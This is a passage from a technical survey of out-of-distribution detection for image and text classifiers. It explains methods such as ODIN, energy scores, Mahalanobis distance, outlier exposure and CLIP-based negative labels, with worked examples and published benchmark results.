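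An outlier's position can also make it easier to reconstruct than ordinary readings. Suppose a denoiser has learned the office temperatures, and the detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 °C. The denoiser can't tell night readings from day readings, so it always guesses about 15 °C to minimize its average error. That guess is nearly perfect for the outlier at 15 °C but wrong by about 5 °C for ordinary readings. With noise of only 1 °C, the outlier has the larger error. The denoiser corrects ordinary readings to within about half a degree, but usually moves the outlier about 2 °C towards 10 °C or 20 °C.

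DUO therefore also measures how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the noisy image. A reading of 15 °C lies on the border between night and day, so a small change can switch the denoiser's guess from one to the other. The detector standardises both measurements on ordinary images and combines them, without using any outliers.

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with twelve other detectors that use neither labels nor example outliers. The table shows AUROCs for some of them. EigenScore measures how uncertain the denoiser's estimate is, and DiffPath follows the path an image takes as the diffusion model turns it into noise.

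| Detector | Trained on CIFAR-10, outliers from SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, outliers from CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, outliers from CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100, outliers from CelebA | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density from a diffusion model | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 58.4% |
| Typicality test | 71.4% | 55.8% | 53.8% | 46.4% | 70.1% |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 94.4% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 49.6% | 81.7% |
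| DiffPath | 72.9% | 55.4% | 47.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| EigenScore | 81.0% | 88.0% | 64.2% | 42.7% | 83.8% |
| DUO | 98.6% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 54.4% | 89.7% |

These figures come from DUO's own developers. If they hold up, diffusion models can now detect the house numbers that Glow missed, though plain density still does little better than chance. After training on CIFAR-10, most of the detectors are much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 photos than house numbers, which fits the general rule that subtle outliers are harder to detect.

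The faces in CelebA are an exception to the rule that extreme outliers are easier to detect than subtle ones. They look nothing like the animals, plants and objects in CIFAR-100, yet DUO detects them less well than it detects the similar photos in CIFAR-10, and EigenScore does worse than chance on them. DiffPath detects the faces well when trained on CIFAR-100 but scores only 32.8% when trained on house numbers, while DUO scores 99.6% with the same training data.

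The methods also differ greatly in speed. On one data-centre graphics processor, DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, EigenScore takes 9.5 seconds, and LMD, an older method that blanks out parts of the image and has the model fill them in, takes 191 seconds. All of them need a diffusion model trained on the ordinary data, which the DUO paper acknowledges may be impractical when such data are scarce or training requires a lot of computation.

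## Detection from a classifier's confidence and internal features

Density models and autoencoders are extra networks that somebody has to train. If a system already contains a classifier, a cheaper detector can reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. The network first turns an input x into a list of features, z. Its last layer then computes one logit for each class k:

f_k(x) = w_k · z + b_k

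where w_k is the list of weights for that class and b_k is a constant. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can take its score from the probabilities, the logits or the features.

### Maximum softmax probability

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel published in 2016 uses the probability of the predicted class:

p_max(x) = exp(f_max) / Σ exp(f_k)

s(x) = −p_max(x)

where f_max is the largest logit. The minus sign makes the least confident predictions the most unusual.

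In one test, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on the *Wall Street Journal* to label words by part of speech. Their outlier detector had an AUROC of 80% on words from tweets but only 61% on words from blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper. This fits the rule that subtle outliers are harder to detect, but the results for their classifier of handwritten digits do not. There, AUROC was 96% for other handwritten characters, which look quite like digits, and 90% for random noise, which looks nothing like them.

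The same score also separates correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary inputs, with an AUROC of 93% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Low confidence can therefore come from an unfamiliar input or from a familiar one that is hard to label.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved the score without retraining the classifier. Their method, ODIN, has three steps:

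1. Divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. They often used T = 1,000.
2. Change each pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability.
3. Feed the altered image to the network and use its top probability, with a minus sign, as the outlier score.

In symbols, with S(x; T) for the top probability at temperature T, the altered image is

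x̃ = x − ε sign(−∇ log S(x; T))

The second step helps because the change tends to raise the confidence of in-distribution images more than that of outliers.

Dividing all the logits by the same temperature doesn't change which class scores highest for an input, but it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence score.

| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 1,000 |
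|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, −9 | 99.33% | 33.60% |
| 10, 4, 4 | 99.51% | 33.47% |

At T = 1, the result depends almost entirely on the closest rivals, so the second input looks more confident. When T is very large, exp(f/T) is close to 1 + f/T, and the top probability among N classes is approximately

(1/N) × (1 + (f_max − average logit) / T)

ODIN then ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average logit. The top logit is 8 above the average for the first input and 4 above for the second. With two classes, temperature doesn't change the ranking, because the input with the larger gap between its two logits scores higher at any temperature.

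For a network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped photos from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, plain softmax confidence did worse on random noise than on shrunken TinyImageNet photos by FPR95 (95.4% against 82.2%) but better by AUROC (81.8% against 70.4%). Most of the noise must have scored above the least confident 5% of ordinary photos but below the majority of them. ODIN cut FPR95 to 0.2% for the noise and 44.3% for the shrunken photos. Liang and colleagues also measured how similar the data sets were and found that outliers more like the training data were generally harder to detect.

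These results somewhat overstate how well ODIN would work in practice. For each set of outliers, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 of the images to choose T and ε, then tested on the rest. A developer who doesn't know what the outliers will be can't do that. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of outliers for tuning seemed unimportant, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the procedure so that choosing ε needs no outliers.

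### Maximum logit and energy

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later researchers concluded that ODIN worked mainly because a high temperature brings the score back towards the raw logits. They therefore tried using the largest logit directly:

s(x) = −f_max

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits, which they call the energy:

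E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k)

Higher energy means a more unusual input. Two inputs with three logits each show what these scores add.

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 1 | 0.9999 | 12 | −12.0 |
| 5, −4, −6 | 0.9999 | 5 | −5.0 |

For the first input, the exponentials are about 162,755, 20 and 3. The logarithm of their sum is 12.0001, so the energy is about −12. The second input's logits are each 7 lower, so the two inputs have the same softmax probabilities at any temperature. The largest logit and the energy both show that the second input activated every class much more weakly.

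The scores are related by

log p_max(x) = f_max + E(x)

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the energy and the largest logit. When one class dominates, these two terms nearly cancel, so the confidence barely reflects how large that logit is. Confidence can also be low for an ordinary photo. If a picture shows both a cat and a dog, the logits might be 12, 12 and 1. The top probability is then only 50%, but the energy is −12.7, so the input still looks familiar.

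In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.99 on a house number from SVHN, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of outliers, using energy instead of confidence reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell on SVHN and on the close-ups in Textures, so energy mostly helped at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

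Liu and colleagues also argue that energy has a firmer theoretical basis, because it can define a probability model in which high energy means low density. Training does lower the energy of the training data by pushing up the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and is identical for the two inputs in the table, so it doesn't directly require familiar inputs to have logits of 12 instead of 5. Energy works to the extent that networks respond more strongly to patterns they have learned, which is an empirical matter.

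### Distances between features

The features contain information that the last layer discards, so a detector can also measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Suppose a network computes two features. Cats cluster around (−5, 0) and dogs around (5, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and the last layer uses only the first feature. If an aeroplane has features (5, 8), the network classifies it as a dog with the same confidence as a typical dog, even though it is eight standard deviations from the centre of the dog cluster.

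The class-wise Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all the classes. Having a separate centre for each class avoids treating an input halfway between two classes as the most normal of all. The nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance from z to its k-th nearest training example in feature space.

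ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. As Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) describe it in *CORE*, it measures the part of the features that lies outside the classifier's own directions and combines its length with the energy:

s(x) = α‖r‖ + E(x)

where r is that leftover part and α is a scaling factor. The aeroplane at (5, 8) would have a large r, and the typical dog a small one.

### Trimming activations

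Two other methods alter the features (also called activations) and then recompute the logits. ReAct lowers any activation above a threshold to that threshold, because outliers tend to produce a few unusually large activations.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. An ordinary dog with activations 3, 4, 2 and 2 has a dog logit of 10. An outlier with activations 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 20 has a higher dog logit, 11. With a threshold of 4, ReAct leaves the dog's activations unchanged but reduces the outlier's 20 to 4, which lowers the outlier's logit to 3.

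ASH instead sets activations below a chosen percentile to zero, in effect treating them as noise, and keeps the larger ones.

Yang and colleagues tested all these scores except ODIN on several networks. For each network, the table shows each score's AUROC averaged over eight sets of outliers. ResNets are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers adapted to images. The last row shows their own method, CORE.

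| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.2% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| Maximum logit | 80.2% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 80.3% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.5% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| ViM | 80.3% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
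| ReAct | 80.4% | 86.2% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| ASH | 80.8% | 83.7% | 36.8% | 53.4% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

Softmax confidence is never the best score here, but it never does very badly. ASH does worse than chance on ViT. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ASH's assumption that most activations are near zero, which is true of many convolutional networks but not of transformers. The nearest-neighbour result on ViT is partly due to the test setup, which let the detector store only 1% of the ImageNet training images. With all of them, its AUROC was 77.8%.

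### Confidence far from the training data

An input that is far enough from anything in the training data ought to leave a classifier unsure. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network does the opposite. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The proof follows an input x as it is multiplied by a larger and larger number α:

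1. As long as the same units are switched on, everything the network does is multiplication by fixed weights and addition. Its logits are therefore Vx + a, for some fixed table of weights V and list of constants a. The network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.
2. As α grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good.
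3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. The gap between the winning class and every other class therefore grows in proportion to α, and the top probability approaches 100%.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5α − 1. At α = 2, each class has a probability of 50%. At α = 10, the more likely class has 98%, and at α = 20 it has 99.99%.

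The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or similar piecewise linear units. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, because such classes would stay tied. Hein and colleagues think such a match would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every starting direction. The proof does not cover transformers such as ViT, whose attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

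The most important condition is that inputs can be arbitrarily large. A temperature reading from a broken sensor can be, but pixel values have a fixed range. To test images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network classified it with 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, and 99.9% of the resulting images were still classified with more than 95% confidence.

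ODIN can't solve this. Dividing the logits by a temperature only raises the α needed to reach the same confidence, and ODIN's change to the pixels increases the confidence further. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. That is right for softmax probabilities but too strong for logits. In the final region, the magnitude of at least one logit grows without limit, so a detector could flag implausibly large positive or negative logits. Energy with an ordinary one-sided threshold fails if the largest logit keeps increasing, because the energy then keeps falling. A distance between features should usually catch such inputs, since the features normally grow in proportion to α as well.

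### Remedies for overconfidence

One remedy is a different kind of classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the input's similarity to the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here α_kl are learned weights and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Every logit approaches zero far from all the examples, so the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, but they say it is an open problem to get the same guarantee from a class of neural networks.

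Their practical remedies keep the ReLU network and change the training. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them:

loss = usual loss on real images + λ × average of log p_max on noise

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the altered version that makes the network most confident, and penalises the confidence on that version. It allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

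The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" is noise that an algorithm has altered to make the network confident.

| Outliers | Usual training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photos) | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

With usual training, softmax confidence detects noise less well than photos from CIFAR-100, so noise is another exception to the general rule that extreme outliers are easier to detect than subtle ones. Both remedies fix this without reducing accuracy on ordinary photos, and they greatly improve detection of house numbers, which neither network saw in training. But they don't improve detection of the subtle outliers in CIFAR-100, evidently because training a network to be unsure about noise doesn't teach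 it how one kind of animal or vehicle differs from another.

The theorem also applies to ACET, because the network still uses ReLUs. ACET raised the median multiplier from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Doubt about the label

Li and colleagues make a broader objection that applies to ordinary images as well as scaled-up noise. A classifier's confidence measures uncertainty about which known class to choose, but a developer wants to know whether the input came from another source. These can differ in two ways.

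First, in-distribution inputs can have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photos contain several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a screen. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photos and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, which contains photos of classes outside the thousand that the classifiers learned. Confidence and logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%, so the classifiers' confidence was about as low for the in-distribution photos with several labels as for real outliers.

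Second, a classifier can be confident about the label of an OOD input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It confidently classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet behaved similarly with pictures of stripes, and every logit score the researchers tested detected those pictures about as well as chance.

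These failures are common enough to affect averages. Over 14 networks and three sets of outliers, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) all averaged above 60%. Some of the networks were large and had been trained on far more data than ImageNet. The results for a ResNet-50, which was not one of these, show how the outliers affect the comparison between scores.

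| Outliers | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD (new classes) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Textures (surfaces and patterns) | 66.2% | 54.4% |

The raw logit makes detection considerably better on textures, which differ most obviously from ordinary photos, but slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. The other three ResNets in the comparison show the same pattern. A plausible reason is that textures activate all the classes weakly, while a photo of a new kind of animal strongly activates the class it most resembles.

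### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Feature distances don't rely on the classifier's confidence in a label, but they do depend on what the network has learned to represent. In Li and colleagues' network for classifying aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the class-wise Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7% for detecting dogs as outliers, although the network classified the three classes it was trained on with 95% accuracy. Using the logits can't fix this, because the network computes them from the same features.

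To measure how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle. This is a linear classifier that receives the features of both ordinary photos and outliers, with labels saying which is which. No real detector has that advantage. They tried it on four networks trained on ImageNet and divided the errors of the Mahalanobis score into two main parts:

- **Indistinguishable features:** the error that remains even for the oracle. The network has not separated these outliers from ordinary photos.
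- **Irrelevant features:** the error that disappears when the Mahalanobis score uses only the most helpful directions in feature space. The difference is there, but other features drown it out.

To find the helpful directions, they ran principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, on ordinary photos and outliers together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle for the two transformers.

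The second kind of error is the same dilution that makes one shifted measurement among 10,000 hard to detect. A developer can't remove it in advance because the directions that help detection depend on the outliers. Li and colleagues found that the best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the same score worse at detecting outliers from Textures and iNaturalist.

The paper calls the oracle's error irreducible for any method that uses the features, which is a slight overstatement. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so its error only estimates the limit. The result about irrelevant features doesn't depend on this claim. The features contained useful information, but the Mahalanobis score had no way to separate it from the rest.

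Li and colleagues combined confidence with distance by adding the standardised softmax and Mahalanobis scores. This helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

### Disagreement between networks

Another response is to train several networks and compare their predictions. This can distinguish an ambiguous photo from an unfamiliar one, which a single network's confidence can't do. If two networks each assign a photo a 50% probability of being a cat and 50% of being a dog, their matching predictions suggest that the photo is ambiguous. If one assigns 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the average is still 50% each, but the uncertainty comes entirely from their disagreement, which suggests that the photo is unfamiliar.

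Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. In terms of entropy,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

In the example, the left side of the formula is 1 bit for both photos, but the disagreement is 0 bits for the ambiguous photo and 1 bit for the other. Bayesian methods apply the same formula to a whole distribution of possible weights instead of a few separately trained networks.

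Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited data, the networks would all agree, and a detector based on disagreement would find no outliers, although outliers would still exist. They tested this by adding a Bayesian last layer to a trained network and teaching it to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the model got worse at detecting outliers, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

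The experiment supports the objection for a last layer, which has relatively few weights for the data to determine. It is weaker evidence for whole networks trained separately. Two large networks can agree on every ordinary photo and still have learned different features. They may then disagree about an outlier, however much ordinary data they were trained on, but their training doesn't guarantee that they will.

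### Text and language models

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in BART, a language model trained on a data set called Multi-NLI. Each item has two sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time. They then tested four logit scores on two other collections:

| Collection | FPR95, best of the four scores | FPR95, worst of the four scores |
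|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentences based on image captions) | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| QNLI (questions and Wikipedia text) | 82.6% | 88.4% |

A detector that scored texts at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the scores were useless on SNLI. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the detector's purpose. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so it is a covariate shift, and a developer may be happy for the model to answer. QNLI is a stronger example because its items pair a question with a passage, and the model's three labels don't fit them properly.

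Confidence is still harder to interpret in large language models that generate text. At each step, the model's softmax gives probabilities for the next word. After "My favourite colour is", the top probability is low because many words are plausible, even though the text is ordinary. A meaningless string repeated fifty times is easy to continue, so the top probability can be high.

A developer can instead record the model's internal activations for a set of ordinary prompts, then use Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance to measure how far each new prompt's activations are from that set. This avoids the problem of having many acceptable next words, but irrelevant features remain a problem because activations also reflect a prompt's language, topic and length. A harmless prompt in an unusual language may be farther from the reference set than a subtly abnormal one in English.

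### Separating confidence from membership

Li and colleagues show that neither confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input came from another source. These scores can still be useful when they usually correlate with the input's source. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 78% to 85% on the networks compared above, well above chance. Even with an FPR95 of 66.5%, the detector caught about a third of the outliers while accepting 95% of ordinary photos. Li and colleagues also note that simple scores like this one remain competitive on benchmarks. But their experiments show cases where the scores don't match the input's source, and a developer can't always foresee such cases.

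CORE, the 2026 method from the comparison above, tries to make better use of both signals by separating them. It splits the features into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class, w, and a part at right angles to them:

z_parallel = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

z_leftover = z − z_parallel

The first part determines the logit of the predicted class. Yang and colleagues found that the second part, which does not affect that logit, tends to point in a characteristic direction for genuine members of each class. CORE therefore computes a confidence score, which is the energy with its sign reversed, and a membership score, which is the cosine of the angle between z_leftover and the average leftover direction for the predicted class. It standardises both scores on training data and adds them. A low total indicates an outlier.

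For example, suppose the weights for "dog" are (1, 0, 0) and most dogs have features near (4, 3, 0), so their leftover part is near (0, 3, 0). An outlier with features (4, 0, 3) has the same dog logit, but its leftover part, (0, 0, 3), is at right angles to the dogs', so its membership score is 0 instead of a typical dog's 1.

Averaged over five networks, confidence alone had an AUROC of 80.6%, membership alone 81.3% and the two together 84.9%, the highest average of the 17 methods tested. About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the leftover directions on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the right angle between the two parts, which they say makes the two scores fail approximately independently. The right angle doesn't guarantee this, because the leftover part still affects the logits of the other classes and therefore the energy. The correlations between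 the scores were 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases they examined, low enough for each score to detect some outliers that the other misses.

CORE's improvement is modest, and it was reported by the method's own developers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs, CORE still accepted an average of 59.2% of outliers (its FPR95). On the two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a method that adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores did clearly better than CORE.

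CORE can also make subtle outliers harder to detect. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the membership score raised AUROC on house numbers from 83.5% to 89.5% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 photos from 79.2% to 77.4%. Yang and colleagues explain that the leftover features of such similar photos point in much the same directions as those of the training data. Yet the hardest of the eight sets for that network was MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the photos in CIFAR-100. Energy's AUROC on MNIST was 73.1%, and CORE's was 76.2%.

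## Training with example outliers and using large pretrained models

The detectors described so far learn mostly from ordinary data, which doesn't show which differences will matter. Developers can supply that knowledge by showing the network example outliers during training, or by starting from a network already trained on a far larger collection of images or text. Such a network represents many differences that it would never learn from the task's data alone.

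### Outlier exposure

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed outlier exposure in 2018. The developer collects images that belong to none of the classifier's classes and trains the network to be unsure about them. CEDA does much the same with noise, but outlier exposure uses real data. For K classes, the loss is

loss = average of −log p_y on ordinary images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k on outliers

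where p_y is the probability of the correct class, p_k is the probability of class k, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an aeroplane 50% for each class, this term is 0.69. If it gives 99% and 1%, the term is 2.31. After training, the detector uses softmax confidence as before.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is easy to work out. For an image x whose correct class is clear, the loss is lowest when the top probability is

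p_max(x) = (1 + r/K) / (1 + r), with r = α p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Here p_out is the density of the example outliers, so r is the likelihood ratio multiplied by α. With ten classes, confidence is 100% when r is 0, 55% when r is 1, and close to 10% when r is very large. Ranking inputs by confidence then gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible rule, but only for outliers like the examples.

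### A "none of these" class

A more direct approach is to add an extra class to the classifier and label all the example outliers with it. The probability of that class is the outlier score. With perfect training, this score also rises with the likelihood ratio, so it has the same limitation.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is understandable, because fur is enough to tell a porcupine from a keyboard, a cup or a skyscraper, and the training data included no furry animals as examples of "none of these".

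### Synthetic outliers

Developers can try to fill such gaps by making more outliers. MixOE blends an ordinary image with an example outlier and blends their labels in the same proportions. With ten classes, a blend of 70% dog and 30% aeroplane (the outlier) has a target of 73% for "dog" and 3% for each other class, because the outlier's 30% is split evenly among all ten. DOE transforms the example outliers in ways that make them harder for the current network to detect. DAL trains the network on the distribution it handles worst among all those within a set distance of the example outliers.

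VOS needs no real outliers because it generates artificial features at the sparse edges of each class. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), VOS had an average AUROC of 91.2% on four sets of outliers to ImageNet, about the same as the energy method (91.5%).

### Recalibrated labels

Outlier exposure trains a network to assign equal probability to every class when it sees an outlier. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that equal probabilities discard the fact that a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. They derive an upper bound on the gap between the network's average confidence on ordinary images and on outliers, and the bound falls if training flattens the predictions too much. A fall in the upper bound doesn't prove that the gap shrinks, so their case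 depends on the experiments.

Their method, AOE, uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the label. It divides the logits by a temperature T, learned during training, and applies softmax. If the school bus has logits of 1, 1 and 4, the network's prediction is 4.5% cat, 4.5% dog and 91% truck. With T = 4, the label becomes 24%, 24% and 51%, instead of 33% for each. As the network learns to match the label, its prediction flattens, and so does the next label. The predictions still move towards equal probabilities, but more gradually.

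### Where example outliers help

Wan and colleagues compared these methods using a ResNet-18. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the example outliers were small photos from 597 other classes. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, they were photos from the other 800. The table shows average AUROCs on subtle (near) and extreme (far) outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
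|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no example outliers | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
| Extra class (OCL) | 94.8% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| MixOE | 88.7% | 91.9% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| DOE | 94.8% | 94.7% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| DAL | 94.4% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
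| AOE | 95.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

On the CIFAR data, outlier exposure greatly improves the detection of subtle outliers, which training on noise had failed to do. With CIFAR-100, it helps much more with subtle outliers than with extreme ones, so the subtle ones end up clearly easier to detect. This is probably because the subtle test outliers are small photos of objects, like the example outliers, while the extreme ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Li and colleagues found something similar with CIFAR-10: outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test sets but not on MNIST's digits.

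On ImageNet-200, training with example outliers helps little in detecting subtle outliers, and every method that does this has a lower AUROC on extreme outliers than plain confidence does. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss but uses no example outliers, reached an AUROC of 93.3% on extreme outliers.

Training with synthetic outliers gives mixed results. On CIFAR-100, DOE and DAL detect extreme outliers better than ordinary outlier exposure does, but they do worse on subtle ones. MixOE barely improves on using the classifier's confidence alone.

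AOE improves on outlier exposure in every column, though by only 0.02 percentage points on subtle outliers to CIFAR-100. The explanation for these gains is less secure. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about similarities such as that between a school bus and a truck. On CIFAR-100, these did as well as AOE on subtle outliers (88.4%) and gave more than half of its gain over outlier exposure on extreme ones (84.1%). Some of AOE's benefit therefore probably comes from avoiding equal labels, whatever replaces them.

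### The cost to accuracy

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. They tested both versions on covariate-shifted images, which show the same classes but look different, including photos from other collections and CIFAR-10 photos with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by over 10%.

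On ordinary photos the cost can be much smaller. In Wan and colleagues' similar experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 94.6%, so a developer who tests only on ordinary photos could overlook most of the damage. (DOE was more costly on ImageNet-200, where accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.9%.)

A network trained with outlier exposure may treat a foggy photo of a cat partly as an outlier, because it differs from the training photos, and give every class nearly the same probability. In theory, this flattening doesn't change which class ranks first, but it means a small error can put the wrong class on top. Outlier exposure therefore suits a system that should reject altered images better than one that should still classify them.

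### Comparing images with words

Large pretrained models are another source of knowledge about outliers. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each network turns its input into a list of features. Training increases the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) for an image and its caption, and reduces it for mismatched pairs. A developer can then classify a photo by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the most similar.

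The simplest CLIP detector, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities with the class names and flags images with a low top probability. NegLabel also compares the image with "negative" words, which it takes from WordNet, a large dictionary database. Its outlier score is

s(x) = N / (C + N)

where C is the sum of exp(similarity / τ) over the class names, N is the same sum over the negative words, and τ is a temperature.

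The example below has invented similarities and τ = 0.01. The classes are "dog" and "cat", and the only negative word is "airliner".

| Photo | "dog" | "cat" | "airliner" | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 99.999% |
| Wolf | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0006% |

The aeroplane is easy to detect, but the wolf is harder because it looks like a dog. If the list also included "wolf", with a similarity of 0.30, the wolf's score would rise to 95%. But NegLabel picks words whose meanings are far from the class names, so it is likely to leave out the words that would identify subtle outliers.

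Negative words can also cause false alarms. Xu and colleagues show an ImageNet photo of a triceratops that matched the negative word "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched its own class. Many weaker matches can also add up to a false alarm. If a dog photo has a similarity of 0.29 with "dog" and 0.24 with each of 2,000 negative words, N is about 13 times C, and the outlier score is 93%.

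Their method, InterNeg, therefore chooses negative words by comparing them with images. It averages the features of 16 training photos from each class and accepts a word only if, for every class, the word is less similar to the average than the class name is. In use, it also converts images it confidently flags as outliers into new negative "words". These are AUROCs with ImageNet as the ordinary data.

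| Detector | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| InterNeg | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| ASH (no text) | 82.2% | 96.1% |

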